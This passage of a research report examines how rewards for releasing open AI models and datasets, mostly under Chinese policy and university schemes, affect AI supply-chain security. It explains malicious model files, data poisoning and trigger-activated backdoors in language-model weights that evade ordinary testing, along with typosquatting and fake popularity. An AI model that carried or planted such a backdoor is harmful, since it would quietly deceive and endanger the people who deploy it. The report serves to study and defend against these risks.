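# Rewards for releasing open AI models and datasets, and the security of the AI supply chain

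## How open models are shared and where an attacker can enter

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download for free. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses the term this way, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. People constantly train these models further, merge them, shrink them to fit on a laptop and put them inside other software. Some get a reward for publishing what they make: a course mark, a point towards promotion, money, crypto tokens, free computing time or a place in a public ranking. This report calls all of these rewards "contribution credit".

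Contribution credit may raise or lower the chance that a harmful model or dataset reaches the people who use open AI, or it may have no effect. The outcome depends on how a model gets from the lab that trained it to the company that runs it, and on who looks at it along the way.

Engineers call that route a supply chain. For ordinary software, the *Build* terminology of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines it as the sequence of steps that results in a finished file. SLSA is an industry specification for protecting those steps. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) count models, datasets and the platforms that host them as parts of the AI supply chain, along with code. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), open-weight models have more complex supply chains than closed models, their copies spread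 quickly and irreversibly, and nobody can monitor them from one place.

### One model from release to installation

A laboratory that trains a language model can share it by uploading the weights to a model hub, a public site where people post and download models and datasets. The best-known hub is Hugging Face, and others include ModelScope and Kaggle. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face.

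Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time somebody changes the repository, and warns visitors if a file looks unsafe, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared five hubs and found documented scanning only at Hugging Face. The other four relied on standard file formats, the isolation of their own computing service, or the user's caution.

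The laboratory may also add a cryptographic signature, which ties the files to its identity and lets a user check whether anyone has altered them after signing. Neither the scan nor the signature shows what the laboratory trained the model on, and the laboratory may choose not to disclose this. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, a statement from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warns that users who get the weights and training code without the training data have little ability to understand or verify the model.

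Next, a student downloads the model, trains it a little further on a public dataset (a step known as fine-tuning) and uploads the result under a new name. The result is a derivative model, the term for any model made from another by further training, merging or compression. Possibly nobody has checked the dataset, and the student may have read only a few dozen of its hundred thousand examples. The student could compare the dataset's checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, with the one its publisher lists, but a match only proves that the download is the same as what the publisher posted. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in seven other countries, points out that a checksum cannot reveal tampering from before publication.

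The hub scans the student's files as it scanned the laboratory's. It also shows which model the student started from, if the student filled in that tag. Researchers depend on these tags. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, used them to find 419 fine-tuned derivatives of models that a security database had flagged. A missing or false tag would prevent this tracing. The tag does not provide provenance in the strict sense, which is a checkable record of who made a file, from what and how.

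A third person, whom neither the laboratory nor the student has met, then compresses the student's model. The usual technique is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, often about four, so that the model runs on a cheap machine. Most people who run models on their own computers run such a copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined how many of these copies an outsider could verify by repeating the compression from the published information and getting an identical file. They could assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, and none recorded enough information to do this. Nineteen of the 198 descriptions named the version of the compression software, but none recorded the settings used to build that software, because the format has no field for those settings.

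This finding concerns record-keeping and is not evidence that any of the 198 was bad. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one common type of processor. Exact reproduction is a realistic goal, since a stranger can already rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, and get the same bytes. For now, though, the laboratory's signature covers a file that the end user never runs. The person doing the compression could sign the smaller copy, which would identify its maker but would not establish that the copy is faithful to the original, because a dishonest maker could validly sign a doctored copy.

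Finally, a company installs the compressed model and a dozen software packages needed to run it. The packages come from a package registry, a public site such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python) from which software installs other people's code. A package that other software needs is called a dependency. Dependencies have their own dependencies, so a company that chose twelve packages may well receive a hundred. Each package has a maintainer, the person or team who controls the project and publishes new versions, often without pay.

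Someone at the company requests a package by name, and the registry returns whatever file currently goes with that name. SLSA's terminology therefore treats the package name as the primary security boundary, and attackers have two well-known ways to get past it. Typosquatting is publishing under a name that people easily mistake for a trusted one. SLSA gives the example of a malicious package with a name similar to Browserify, a JavaScript tool. Maintainer takeover is gaining control of a trusted project by winning its maintainer's trust, taking over their account or claiming a name they abandoned. In both cases the company's installer works as designed. AI packages are also vulnerable. Attackers once published altered versions of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, that secretly mined cryptocurrency, and developers of other projects found the miner running in their own applications.

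Nguyen and colleagues examined public code that refers to flagged models to see what companies themselves check. They found no sign of anyone verifying provenance among the recurring ways that code used the models. The sample is skewed, since developers who check carefully are less likely to use a flagged model. Firms can also do their checking outside the code. Still, a single flagged model can spread widely. One sentiment classifier had over 655,000 downloads, 24 fine-tuned derivatives, 82 public applications and references in 449 code repositories. It was flagged because its file format can run code when loaded, which makes it a risk but does not by itself prove that anyone planted an attack.

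The hub scans files, the laboratory may sign them, and each person downstream mostly trusts the one before. Digregorio and colleagues similarly argue that hubs and the software that loads models often shift responsibility to the user.

### A bad file, a backdoor and poisoned data

An attacker could do different kinds of damage at each of these steps, and the press tends to conflate them. In 2024 the security company JFrog published a post titled *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. The "backdoor" was code in the model file that attacked the user's computer, not something the model had learned. In December 2026 ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* used "poisoned" for models with a remote-access program packed into the file. Distinguishing the kinds of damage matters for contribution credit because defences against one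 may do nothing against another.

A malicious model file attacks the user's computer through code or instructions packed with the model. The attack doesn't depend on what the weights have learned, so the model may answer every question correctly while the file steals passwords.

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model's weights that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. The file is harmless to the computer, but what the model does can be harmful. For example, it might usually write good code but write subtly insecure code whenever the prompt contains a particular phrase.

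Data poisoning is placing harmful examples in data that a model will be trained on. It can produce a backdoor, or it can make the model worse or biased. Someone who controls the training can also build in a backdoor without tampering with anyone else's data. In the running example, an attacker who had poisoned the public dataset would not need to upload a model, because the student would do so in good faith and under a real name. A perfect provenance record would accurately show an honest student using a well-known dataset, and would be useful mainly for tracing the damage afterwards.

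Malicious files are the easiest of the three to deal with, because the file must contain the attack in a form that a computer will act on. Some formats for saving models can contain program instructions. The most common is pickle, long the default for the PyTorch framework. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page describes how the hub lists the outside code that each pickle file calls on. A scanner can read that list without running anything and flag functions that a model should not need. Better still, a publisher can choose a format that can hold only weights, not code. The eight-country guidance recommends such formats and reports few drawbacks.

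Scanners still miss some malicious models. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran four existing scanners on 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, and the scanners caught between 29% and 93% of them. Their own tool loads and runs the model in isolation and monitors what it does to the computer, which catches more but takes longer. Weights-only formats have gaps too. The code that defines the model's structure must come from somewhere else, and as Digregorio and colleagues observe, users then have to trust that source instead. Ali and Case class GGUF as a weights-only format, but GGUF files also carry a chat template, a small script that arranges the user's words before the model receives them. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found harmful instructions in these templates, though an inspector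 could have found them by reading the template.

An inspector cannot find a backdoor by reading the file, as they could a line of code that opens a network connection, because the weights are billions of numbers and no particular number is the malicious one. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise distinguishes tampered code, for which malware scanning is the first defence, from a backdoored model, which has learned a conditional rule and behaves normally under almost all conditions. Ordinary testing will therefore miss a backdoor unless the tester happens on the trigger. Some backdoors can still be detected. Microsoft has built a scanner that runs the model and looks for traces that a trigger leaves in its behaviour, with good results on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It works best where the trigger produces one fixed response. Triggers with varied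 effects, such as insecure code of many kinds, are harder to reconstruct, and Microsoft advises using the scanner as one defence among several.

Poisoned data is hard to find because datasets are huge and a harmful example can look like an ordinary sentence or picture. According to the guidance, detection is even harder when the data was already compromised at its source. A trained model contains no list of the examples it was trained on. But if the poison planted a backdoor, a company with only the weights can still look for traces of it. Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, and its scanner starts by extracting fragments of those examples from the model, sometimes including the trigger. Nguyen and colleagues sorted 753 of developers' online posts about AI project security by problem and remedy, and found that problems with models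 and data often had no concrete fix, or only an indirect one.

Sources define "model poisoning" differently. Microsoft uses the term for putting a backdoor into a model's weights, while the eight-country guidance uses it for any malicious change to a model, including changes that only degrade it. A count of "poisoned models" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the three harms it covers. Nearly all the large counts are of malicious files, because those are what scanners can find.

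### From credit to harm in four links

None of these entry points depends on anybody's getting a reward. Attackers were uploading bad packages and bad models to sites that paid their contributors nothing. What matters is whether credit changes the danger, and for credit to raise it by way of the hubs and registries, four things have to happen in turn:

1. Credit changes what people upload.
2. Those uploads change the rankings and the attention that each item gets.
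3. Attackers make use of that change.
4. Users install the result.

Suppose the student fine-tuned the model for a course that gives marks for publishing and extra marks for downloads, and several hundred classmates upload near-copies. The company's engineer, searching for a small model, finds a page of similar results and picks the one with the most downloads. An attacker who wants the company to install a doctored copy can now hide it more easily among the others, and has a reason to fake its download count. This is the pessimistic scenario, and any step in it could be wrong. The students might have uploaded their models even without the marks. The hub might rank models by something that near-copies don't affect. Attackers might be content with the methods they already have, or the company might only use models from laboratories it knows.

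Contribution credit can also improve security. A course could give marks for documenting training data, or for rebuilding a popular compressed copy of a model and comparing the result with the published copy. This would make well-made models and datasets easier to identify and give attackers fewer opportunities. The effect on security therefore depends largely on which contributions a scheme rewards.

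Each kind of evidence covers different links in the chain. Comparing upload counts before and after a reward scheme starts, changes its rules or shuts down tests whether credit changes what people publish, and sometimes whether rankings move, but it seldom reveals an attack. Measurements of fake popularity and lookalike names are evidence about the rankings and how attackers use them, though people buy fake stars for many reasons unrelated to credit. Case reports of maintainer takeovers trace real attacks through to installation, but usually can't show whether a reward played a part. Scans of model hubs show what attackers have placed there, and download counts give a rough upper estimate of how many people took it, but finding few malicious files is not evidence that backdoors are rare. Surveys of maintainers and users cover the last link, what people check before they install.

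Laboratory experiments on poisoned data and backdoors measure how much damage a bad dataset or model can do once somebody uses it, and how little effort the attacker needs. They cannot measure whether offering a course mark or a token payment for a release makes people more likely to end up using a bad dataset or model.

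## What current schemes give credit for

Whether credit changes what people upload depends first on what earns it. A course that gives marks for every uploaded model encourages students to upload many, whereas giving marks only for code that a maintainer has accepted into a working project encourages them to write code worth accepting, which at least one other person will have read. China has made contribution credit national policy, and its published rules range from those issued by the cabinet to the marking scale of a single computer school.

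### China's national policy

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued its opinions on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, a plan to spread AI through almost every industry by 2035. In Clause 11, on open source, the State Council calls for "evaluation and incentive mechanisms for open-source AI contributions" and encourages universities to count such contributions towards students' course credit and staff achievements. It also wants open communities to bring together models, tools and datasets. It does not define a contribution, so a bug fix, a new dataset and a lightly altered copy of an existing model might all qualify.

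In Clause 8, the State Council calls for stronger incentives to supply data and encourages trials of compensation and revenue sharing based on the value the data contributes. Filler would earn less under this approach than if suppliers were paid by volume. But if buyers measure value by how much a model improves on ordinary tests, data that plants a backdoor could still earn full price, because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

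The State Council addresses security separately, in clause 14, where it asks for better assessment and monitoring of risks in models, data and infrastructure. Clause 11 does not make credit depend on such assessment or monitoring, but universities could add that condition themselves.

These clauses are better read as signals than as law. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan compares documents of this kind to a call and response, in which the leadership signals a priority and officials, companies and university presidents respond with whatever they can, expecting a reward for doing something. The signal matters more than the stated targets. Sheehan doubts that the response will be as strong as usual this time, partly because many local governments are short of cash. But course credit and promotion points cost an institution very little, so clause 11 may be one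 of the easier clauses to act on.

In September 2026, China's industry ministry backed counting open-source contributions in research evaluation and the recognition of talent, according to 东方财富网's *工信部：支持高校、科研院所和企业将开源贡献纳入科研评价与人才认定体系* (2026). It will also explore using contributions as an indicator for identifying good small software firms, which would give companies, as well as students and lecturers, a reason to increase their contribution counts. In a separate plan, the ministry encouraged AI start-ups to contribute models, tools and datasets, as 第一财经 reported in *工信部：鼓励人工智能创业企业积极参与开源生态建设* (2026).

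The Chinese Ministry of Education's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026), written with four other government bodies, provides for AI learning communities that certify achievements and encourage teachers and students to take part in open source. The plan does not set a unit of credit.

Both ministries also treat security as a separate task. The industry ministry's software plan has a target of at least five key open-source projects by 2028. According to 崔 (2026) in *“人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案印发*, the plan's security task requires software products to have controllable behaviour and be traceable throughout. Traceability could help with provenance if the ministry applied it to the contributions that earn credit. The security rules for open source in particular seem unfinished. In June 2026, a vice-minister quoted by 周 (2026) in *我国将加快推进开源体系建设* listed better rules for open-source security among the next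 steps.

China's highest court has come closer than either ministry to attaching a benefit to security information. It issued an opinion on AI disputes in September 2026, and 孙 (2026) interviewed the law scholar Zhao Jingwu about it in *开源创新能有多大容错空间*. On Zhao's reading, a publisher who has openly described a project's functions and security risks may escape liability if a third party later misuses it. Courts will also consider the publisher's security measures and how much it disclosed when deciding whether it took reasonable care. This gives publishers a reason to write honest documentation. It would do little about poisoned data, because a student who trained a model on a poisoned dataset in good faith knows of no risk to disclose.

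### Beijing's project targets

In December 2025, Beijing's city government published its own open-source plan for 2026 to 2028. *北京将实现100个行业大模型落地应用* (阳, 2025) lists the plan's goals, which are mostly numbers of projects: ten with international influence, thirty domestic "star" projects (at least ten of them in AI), and a hundred industry models in use. Fake popularity would help a project qualify if officials judged influence by stars or downloads, but it would help much less if they asked engineers who rely on the project.

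Under the plan, the city also encourages hubs to give extra resources to projects that make their first release there, which favours new uploads over the upkeep of old ones. It will support the commercial version of an open-source project that is the first to meet a need in a key industry, by paying a share of the actual purchase price. This support is hard to earn with filler because a customer has to buy and use the product, but the product may still be insecure.

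### What universities count

Universities' actual credit rules are more traditional than clause 11. They mostly count prizes and papers, and an open model earns credit only if it can be treated as one of these.

The computer school of Beijing Institute of Technology, 计算机学院 (2025), lets students exchange points for course credit. Students earn points from subject contests, innovation projects, papers and technical results. One point earns a pass, two a "medium", three a "good" and four or more an "excellent". Students can use points only for an innovation practice course and an internship course, and cannot use the same points twice. Unless the school accepted an uploaded model as a technical result, the student would have to enter it in a contest or write a paper about it, and someone else would judge the work before it earned points.

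Wuhan University's School of Computer Science used a similar list to rank students for graduate places in the 2023 intake. Course grades made up 90% of the score and academic activities 10%, with points for papers, contests and patents. Experts checked the papers for plagiarism, fabrication and false authorship, and students had to defend them in front of the school. This was in effect a provenance check, since it established who did the work. Few model hubs check uploads as thoroughly, although the experts were looking for cheats rather than attackers.

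Hangzhou Dianzi University has added an open-source AI contest, GOAI, to its research points system. 夏 (2026), in *一场开源大赛，照见高校AI人才培养之变*, reports that a team finishing in the top three gets the same recognition as a national first prize in a top-category contest. Of the 2,999 first-round entries, 120 (4%) advanced. Judges put more weight on whether a project runs, and whether others can verify and reproduce it, than on its documents, so a student gains no points by uploading many weak models.

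The organisers still found that university projects that worked in a demonstration often failed on unusual inputs, and that the teams had less experience than industrial ones with documentation and long-term maintenance. Robustness, documentation and maintenance matter most to people who install a project a year later, but a contest that ends on a fixed date gives nobody a reason to work on them afterwards.

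A course on open-source software at East China Normal University grades open-source contributions directly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the scoring method they developed for it in *OpenRank contribution evaluation method and empirical study in open-source course*. OpenRank works somewhat like PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. Contributors score higher when their activity connects them with other active people and projects. This should be harder to inflate than a count of changes, and the teacher doesn't have to read everything. But OpenRank measures collaboration, and a careless or malicious change can also attract a lot of collaboration. Chinese industry was working on scores for contributors before the State Council asked for them. In 2023, 中国电子工业标准化技术协会 published a standard for assessing contributors, *信息技术 开源治理 第 5 部分：开源贡献者评估模型*.

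### Open Source Summer

Open Source Summer has the most detailed rules of the Chinese schemes. The Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences started it in 2020, using Google's Summer of Code as a model. It pays students to do set tasks for open-source projects, with a developer from the project as mentor. In the first year, 42 communities offered 388 tasks, and 288 students took part and solved 151 problems. By the end of 2025, the programme had involved 12,257 students from 1,026 universities, according to 赵 (2026), in *学生变“导师” 1.2万余人主动参与“第二次高考”*.

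Wu Yanjun, who heads the institute, had seen newcomers in Chinese open-source training crowd into popular projects and make duplicate contributions, which he calls "stampede" open source. The organisers therefore publish tasks from what he calls "dark spots", important components that few Chinese developers maintain. Wu was mainly concerned about national dependence on foreign maintainers, but steering newcomers to neglected projects could also improve security, provided the existing maintainers have time to review the work.

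The *Student Guide* (2025) for the programme, known in English as OSPP, sets out the 2025 rules. A student applies for one task, and each task takes at most one student. The mentor, the community and the organisers each review the application. The student then works from July to September and submits a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept ("merge") or refuse. They must merge it by the end of October. After a final review in November, the student receives 8,000 yuan for a basic task or 12,000 for an advanced one, before tax.

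The organisers check identity cards or passports and proof of enrolment, and the email address on the code must match the one the student registered. Mentors may not write or alter the code. They compare the result with the plan and look at test results and documentation. The listed criteria don't include security, although mentors may add others, and a careful maintainer would look for flaws before merging anyway. This test is more demanding than a count of uploads. An attacker would need a verified identity, three months and a maintainer's approval to collect about $1,100, and could attack a project more easily without entering.

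AI has since made the test easier to pass. In 2026 the organisers gave that year's tasks to AI models and found that completing one cost little more than $100, compared with the payment of 8,000 yuan. A project may still benefit from a merged change that AI wrote, but maintainers also have to read the bad submissions, and Zhao Yutong's report mentions the burden of large amounts of poor AI-written work. The organisers now run a mode in which students find and propose problems themselves, and engineers from industry decide whether they are worth solving.

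### Free computing at ModelScope

ModelScope, the Chinese model hub that Alibaba helped to found, gives users free computing time. The hub's own account, *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (戴, 周 and colleagues, 2026), puts the total at over 100 million hours on graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. It presents the free time as one reason the hub attracted more than 25 million users, not as a reward for uploads. So a student who fine-tunes a model there saves the same money whether or not they release the result.

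Free computing could still increase the number of derivative models because it makes each one cheaper to produce. The hub held over 170,000 models in March 2026. It also connects computing with release through contests. In one contest on AI for social good, which began in September 2025, the organisers gave models and computing to nearly 800 teams, who published almost 500 projects, all of them through ModelScope. This reward scheme clearly added new items to a hub, but it is unknown how many of the projects would have appeared anyway.

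### Schemes outside China

Universities elsewhere have also begun to give credit for open-source work. *WordPress Credits*, which the WordPress Foundation launched with the University of Pisa, lets students work on the WordPress publishing software with a mentor. Their university can then recognise the time and work as academic credits, internship hours or project work, and counting hours gives students no reason to split one contribution into several.

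Researchers mostly earn credit for data through publication. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has had a separate track for papers about datasets and benchmarks since 2021. Later papers that use a dataset normally cite it. Citations are difficult to take back. After Microsoft withdrew its face dataset MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, researchers kept using and citing copies of it.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards badges to papers whose code or data others can use. One badge requires only a copy in a permanent public archive. Others require reviewers to run the material, or an independent team to reproduce the paper's main results with it. The archived copy helps with provenance because it records which version the reviewers saw. Reviewers judge whether the material works, but material that works can still be unsafe.

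Computing grants give credit before the work is done. Through its TPU Research Cloud, Google lets researchers use its AI chips for free and expects them to share what they produce, for example as a paper or open code. Leaderboards give credit automatically once a model has been built and submitted. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran from 2023 to 2025, ranked submitted models by their scores on fixed tests. Its organisers could flag a model that seemed to have been trained on the test questions, but a model with a backdoor could rank as highly as one without.

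Token networks pay in cryptocurrency. In Bittensor, participants called validators score other participants' work, which in some parts of the network consists of trained models, and the network pays according to the scores. The tea.xyz scheme applied token rewards to software packages.

The table compares these schemes. A dash means that the sources named above give no rule on the point.

| Scheme | What earns credit | Who judges | When credit comes | Withdrawal | Security or provenance check |
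|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Summer, 2025 rules | Merged code that completes a set task | Mentor, then organisers' experts | November, after merging | Organisers disqualify students who also act as mentors | Identity, tests, documentation |
| Hangzhou Dianzi research points | Top-three place in the GOAI contest | Contest judges | After the final | – | Whether the project runs and others can reproduce it |
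| Beijing Institute of Technology course credit | Points from contests, projects, papers and technical results | The computer school | From one point upwards | – | – |
| Beijing support for first solutions | First real use in a key industry | City government | After a purchase | – | – |
| ModelScope free computing | Using the hub | – | Before any release | – | – |
| WordPress Credits | Time and work | The student's university | Up to the university | Up to the university | – |
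| Dataset papers and citations | Acceptance, then reuse by others | Peer reviewers, then later authors | On publication and for years after | Retraction, though citations remain | Description of the data's origin, at some venues |
| ACM badges | Archived, working or reproduced material | Reviewers or an independent team | Around publication | No routine recheck | A fixed archive copy |
| Google TPU Research Cloud | A successful application | Google | Before any release | Google can end access | – |
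| Open LLM Leaderboard | Test scores | Automatic tests | After the tests | Organisers could flag entries | Training on test questions |
| Bittensor | Scores relative to rivals | Validators | Continuously | Future payments can fall, past ones stand | Depends on the part of the network |

None of these schemes generally requires a search for backdoors as a condition of credit. Several make it harder to fake a contributor, which helps somewhat against attackers who rely on throwaway accounts. A bigger gap is that authors gain no further credit for reporting flaws they discover late in their own models. A researcher may find a backdoor months after release, when the student already has the mark and Open Source Summer has paid the bonus.

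### What rules leave open

The rules show what earns credit, but not how people respond to it. Hangzhou Dianzi University sent over 100 teams to GOAI, and the local newspaper attributes their enthusiasm to the university's research points. The points may well have helped, but the contest also had a prize fund of five million yuan, and it drew more than 14,000 developers from 91 countries, most of whom had no reason to care about one university's points. Isolating the effect of the points would require knowing how many teams a similar university sent without them.

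ModelScope asked its users more directly whether they would release their own improvements to open work. Of the 10,252 who answered, 46% were very willing, 36% were willing under certain conditions, 15% were willing because of incentives, and about 3% were rather unwilling. Taken at face value, most would release their work without a reward and roughly one in seven would need one, so credit would increase uploads moderately. However, the respondents were users of an open-source hub answering that hub's own survey, and saying they would release a model is much easier than preparing it for release.

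In the same survey, 53% reported job opportunities and 39% reported income. The question covered the effects of both AI and open-source communities on careers, so the hub overstates the result when it concludes that open-source contributions produced these gains. If that conclusion is even partly right, the job market already rewards open work, and a course mark adds only a little to a motive that many contributors have.

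People in Chinese universities are wary of new numerical measures because their institutions spent years judging staff by papers, grants and titles, and are now trying to stop. *大学分类评价重新定义好老师* (吴, 2026) reports that several university leaders fear falling into a new trap of numerical indicators. In the same article, Zhang Duanhong of Tongji University warns that without sound standards the new emphasis on teaching will become another form-filling exercise, and Ding Yan of Fudan University says that teachers want to get away from evaluation by "work points".

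They were discussing evaluation in general, not open-source AI. But clause 11 gives universities something new to count when they are trying to rely less on counts, and uploads, likes and downloads are the easiest numbers to collect from a model hub. Some of the reformers have chosen measures that are harder to collect. The Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences, for instance, has begun to consider how many of a researcher's seeds survive.

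## What economic theory predicts

A model hub can count uploads and downloads automatically, but it cannot easily count the hours somebody spent checking a dataset. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard account of what happens when an employer pays for the part of a job that is easy to count. Such pay motivates people, but it also draws their attention away from other tasks. In one of the paper's examples, teachers who are paid according to test scores may work harder, but they may also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not cover. Similarly, factory workers who earn more for a higher volume may let quality slip or neglect the machines.

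### Counted releases and uncounted care

A simple version of the argument has one contributor, who divides effort between releases that earn credit (t₁) and care that earns none (t₂). Care includes documentation, provenance records and checks on the data. The contributor's payoff is:

βt₁ + vt₂ − ½(t₁² + t₂²) − k·t₁·t₂

The credit rate β is what the contributor gets for each unit of effort spent on releases. The value v is what they get from each unit of care without any credit, such as pride or the knowledge that users are safe. The squared terms are the burden of effort, which grows faster than the effort itself because the tenth hour of work is more tiring than the first. The parameter k, which must lie between −1 and 1, measures how much work on one task makes the other harder. It is positive if the two tasks compete for the same free time, zero if they are independent and negative if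 they help each other.

The contributor does best when a little more effort on either task would bring in exactly as much as it costs. For releases this means β = t₁ + kt₂, and for care v = t₂ + kt₁. Solving the two equations together gives:

t₁ = (β − kv)/(1 − k²) and t₂ = (v − kβ)/(1 − k²)

Suppose k is 0.5 and v is 1. At a credit rate of 1, the contributor puts 0.67 units of effort into releases and the same amount into care. If the rate rises to 1.5, effort on releases doubles to 1.33 and care halves to 0.33, so each release gets a quarter as much care as before. At a rate of 2, care reaches zero. The contributor is still as honest and values care as much, but has less time for it.

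The result depends on k being positive. At k = 0, credit has no effect on care. At k = −0.5, the same rise in credit increases care from 2 to 2.33. k could be negative if a contributor who makes frequent releases builds tools that record the training data automatically, or hears about mistakes from users.

The result also fails if the scheme rewards care. In the example with k = 0.5, a reward of 0.25 for each unit of care offsets the fall in care caused by the higher credit rate. Care returns to 0.67, and effort on releases is 1.17, still 75% more than at the start. But care is hard to measure well enough to reward. A scheme can partly solve this by giving credit only for work that has passed a check, as Open Source Summer does with merged code.

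If nobody can measure care, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend rewarding the competing task less. Their general formula, applied to the simple version with an accurate count of releases, gives a best credit rate of B₁ − kB₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to users of a unit of effort on releases and on care. If k is 0.5 and a unit of effort on care is worth twice as much to users as one on releases, the best rate is zero. They use similar reasoning to explain why many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer could measure part of the output. Their explanation assumes that people do some work without extra pay. That assumption seems reasonable for open models, since most respondents to ModelScope's survey said they would release their work without a reward.

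The model covers one contributor who is already active, so it leaves out people who start contributing to get credit. These newcomers might take less care than existing contributors, which would lower average care even if nobody changed their habits.

### When a count becomes a target

The contributor in this model makes real releases, but metric gaming can raise the count without them. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (2006) that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. For example, a high download count probably means that many people found a model useful, but once a hub rewards downloads, it may mean that somebody ran a bot. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and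 Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to Keith Hoskin and credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

The social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar view in the 1970s from evaluations of government programmes. He argued that using a number to make decisions corrupts both the number and the activity it measures. Soviet factories with targets set by weight made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, while those with targets set by number of items made the smallest nails. On a hub, credit per model would favour many small variants of one model, and credit per gigabyte of data would favour large datasets. But Campbell noted that the census and the cost-of-living index seemed fairly resistant to distortion, and that outside evaluators had uncovered some of the cheating he described.

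El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that how badly a target fails depends on how far the count can stray from the goal it stands for. They write the count as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and ask what happens to the goal as one selects items with increasingly high counts. Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out the case where both the goal and the discrepancy follow a bell curve. If the two are independent and the goal has twice the variance of the discrepancy, about two-thirds of a very high score reflects real merit. The count becomes less informative among the top items, but choosing them still works. They call this the "benign" case.

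Extreme discrepancies between a count and what it is meant to measure can be much more common than a bell curve allows. The items at the top are then there mostly because of the discrepancy, and pursuing a higher count is useless or even harmful. Bought downloads could easily produce such extremes, because a bot may be able to add a hundred thousand with little more effort than a hundred. This application goes beyond what Majka and El-Mhamdi proved, since their model did not include a malicious player. Still, it suggests that a hub should worry less about small errors in its counts than about whether anyone can inflate one without limit.

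### Users who cannot judge quality

Fake popularity would do little harm if users could tell which models were good. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a market in which buyers can't judge quality. In its example, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so buyers will pay only 0.75. At that price, the owners of the better remaining cars won't sell either. The same thing happens at every lower price, so no cars are sold.

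Most downloads on a model hub are free, so attention and credit take the place of the price. A student who spent a month checking a dataset may get the same mark as one who spent an afternoon, and the extra care mostly benefits the hub's general reputation. Akerlof's reasoning implies that careful people will cut back or leave. They would probably leave more slowly than the car owners in his example, because a contributor loses nothing by keeping an old model online, while a car owner loses money by selling at a low price.

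Akerlof's argument also depends on the seller knowing more than the buyer. A careless contributor knows how little checking they did, but a student who unknowingly trained a model on a poisoned dataset knows no more about the backdoor than the company that installs the model. Akerlof found that trade continues when both sides are equally ignorant. People would therefore keep sharing and using such models, and there would be no collapse in trade to show that something was wrong.

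*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose in a market like this. The 330 participants made a series of decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, and could delegate each decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Three, six or nine of the ten were "lemons". Participants who saw only the systems' names used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Showing an accuracy score helped enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons, even though a third of the lemons had good scores.

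The score was much less useful when nine of the ten systems were lemons. Three of the four systems with good scores were lemons, compared with one in eight when there were only three lemons. Such a score would be even less useful against backdoors, because nearly every backdoored model would score well.

Limits on credit per person are also hard to enforce because one person can hold many accounts. A student could split fifty uploads among ten accounts, or like their own model from all ten. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Certification would solve the problem, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that somebody must make sure each person gets only one identity, usually by hand or face to face. This may be slow and expensive, and lost or stolen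 identities need cancelling. The same credit rule should be easier to cheat on an anonymous token network than at a university, which has already done most of this work for its students.

### A hub with too few inspectors

More uploads also mean more for the hub to check. For example, a hypothetical hub gets 1,000 uploads a week, two of them malicious. Its staff inspect 200 at random and recognise every malicious upload they inspect. Each malicious upload has a 20% chance of being inspected, so the hub misses an average of 1.6 a week. In general, the average number missed is A × (1 − R/N), where A is the number of malicious uploads, R the number of inspections and N the number of uploads.

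| Invented scenario | Uploads | Malicious | Inspections | Missed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before credit | 1,000 | 2 | 200 | 1.60 |
| Credit triples uploads | 3,000 | 2 | 200 | 1.87 |
| Credit triples uploads and pays for inspections | 3,000 | 2 | 900 | 1.40 |
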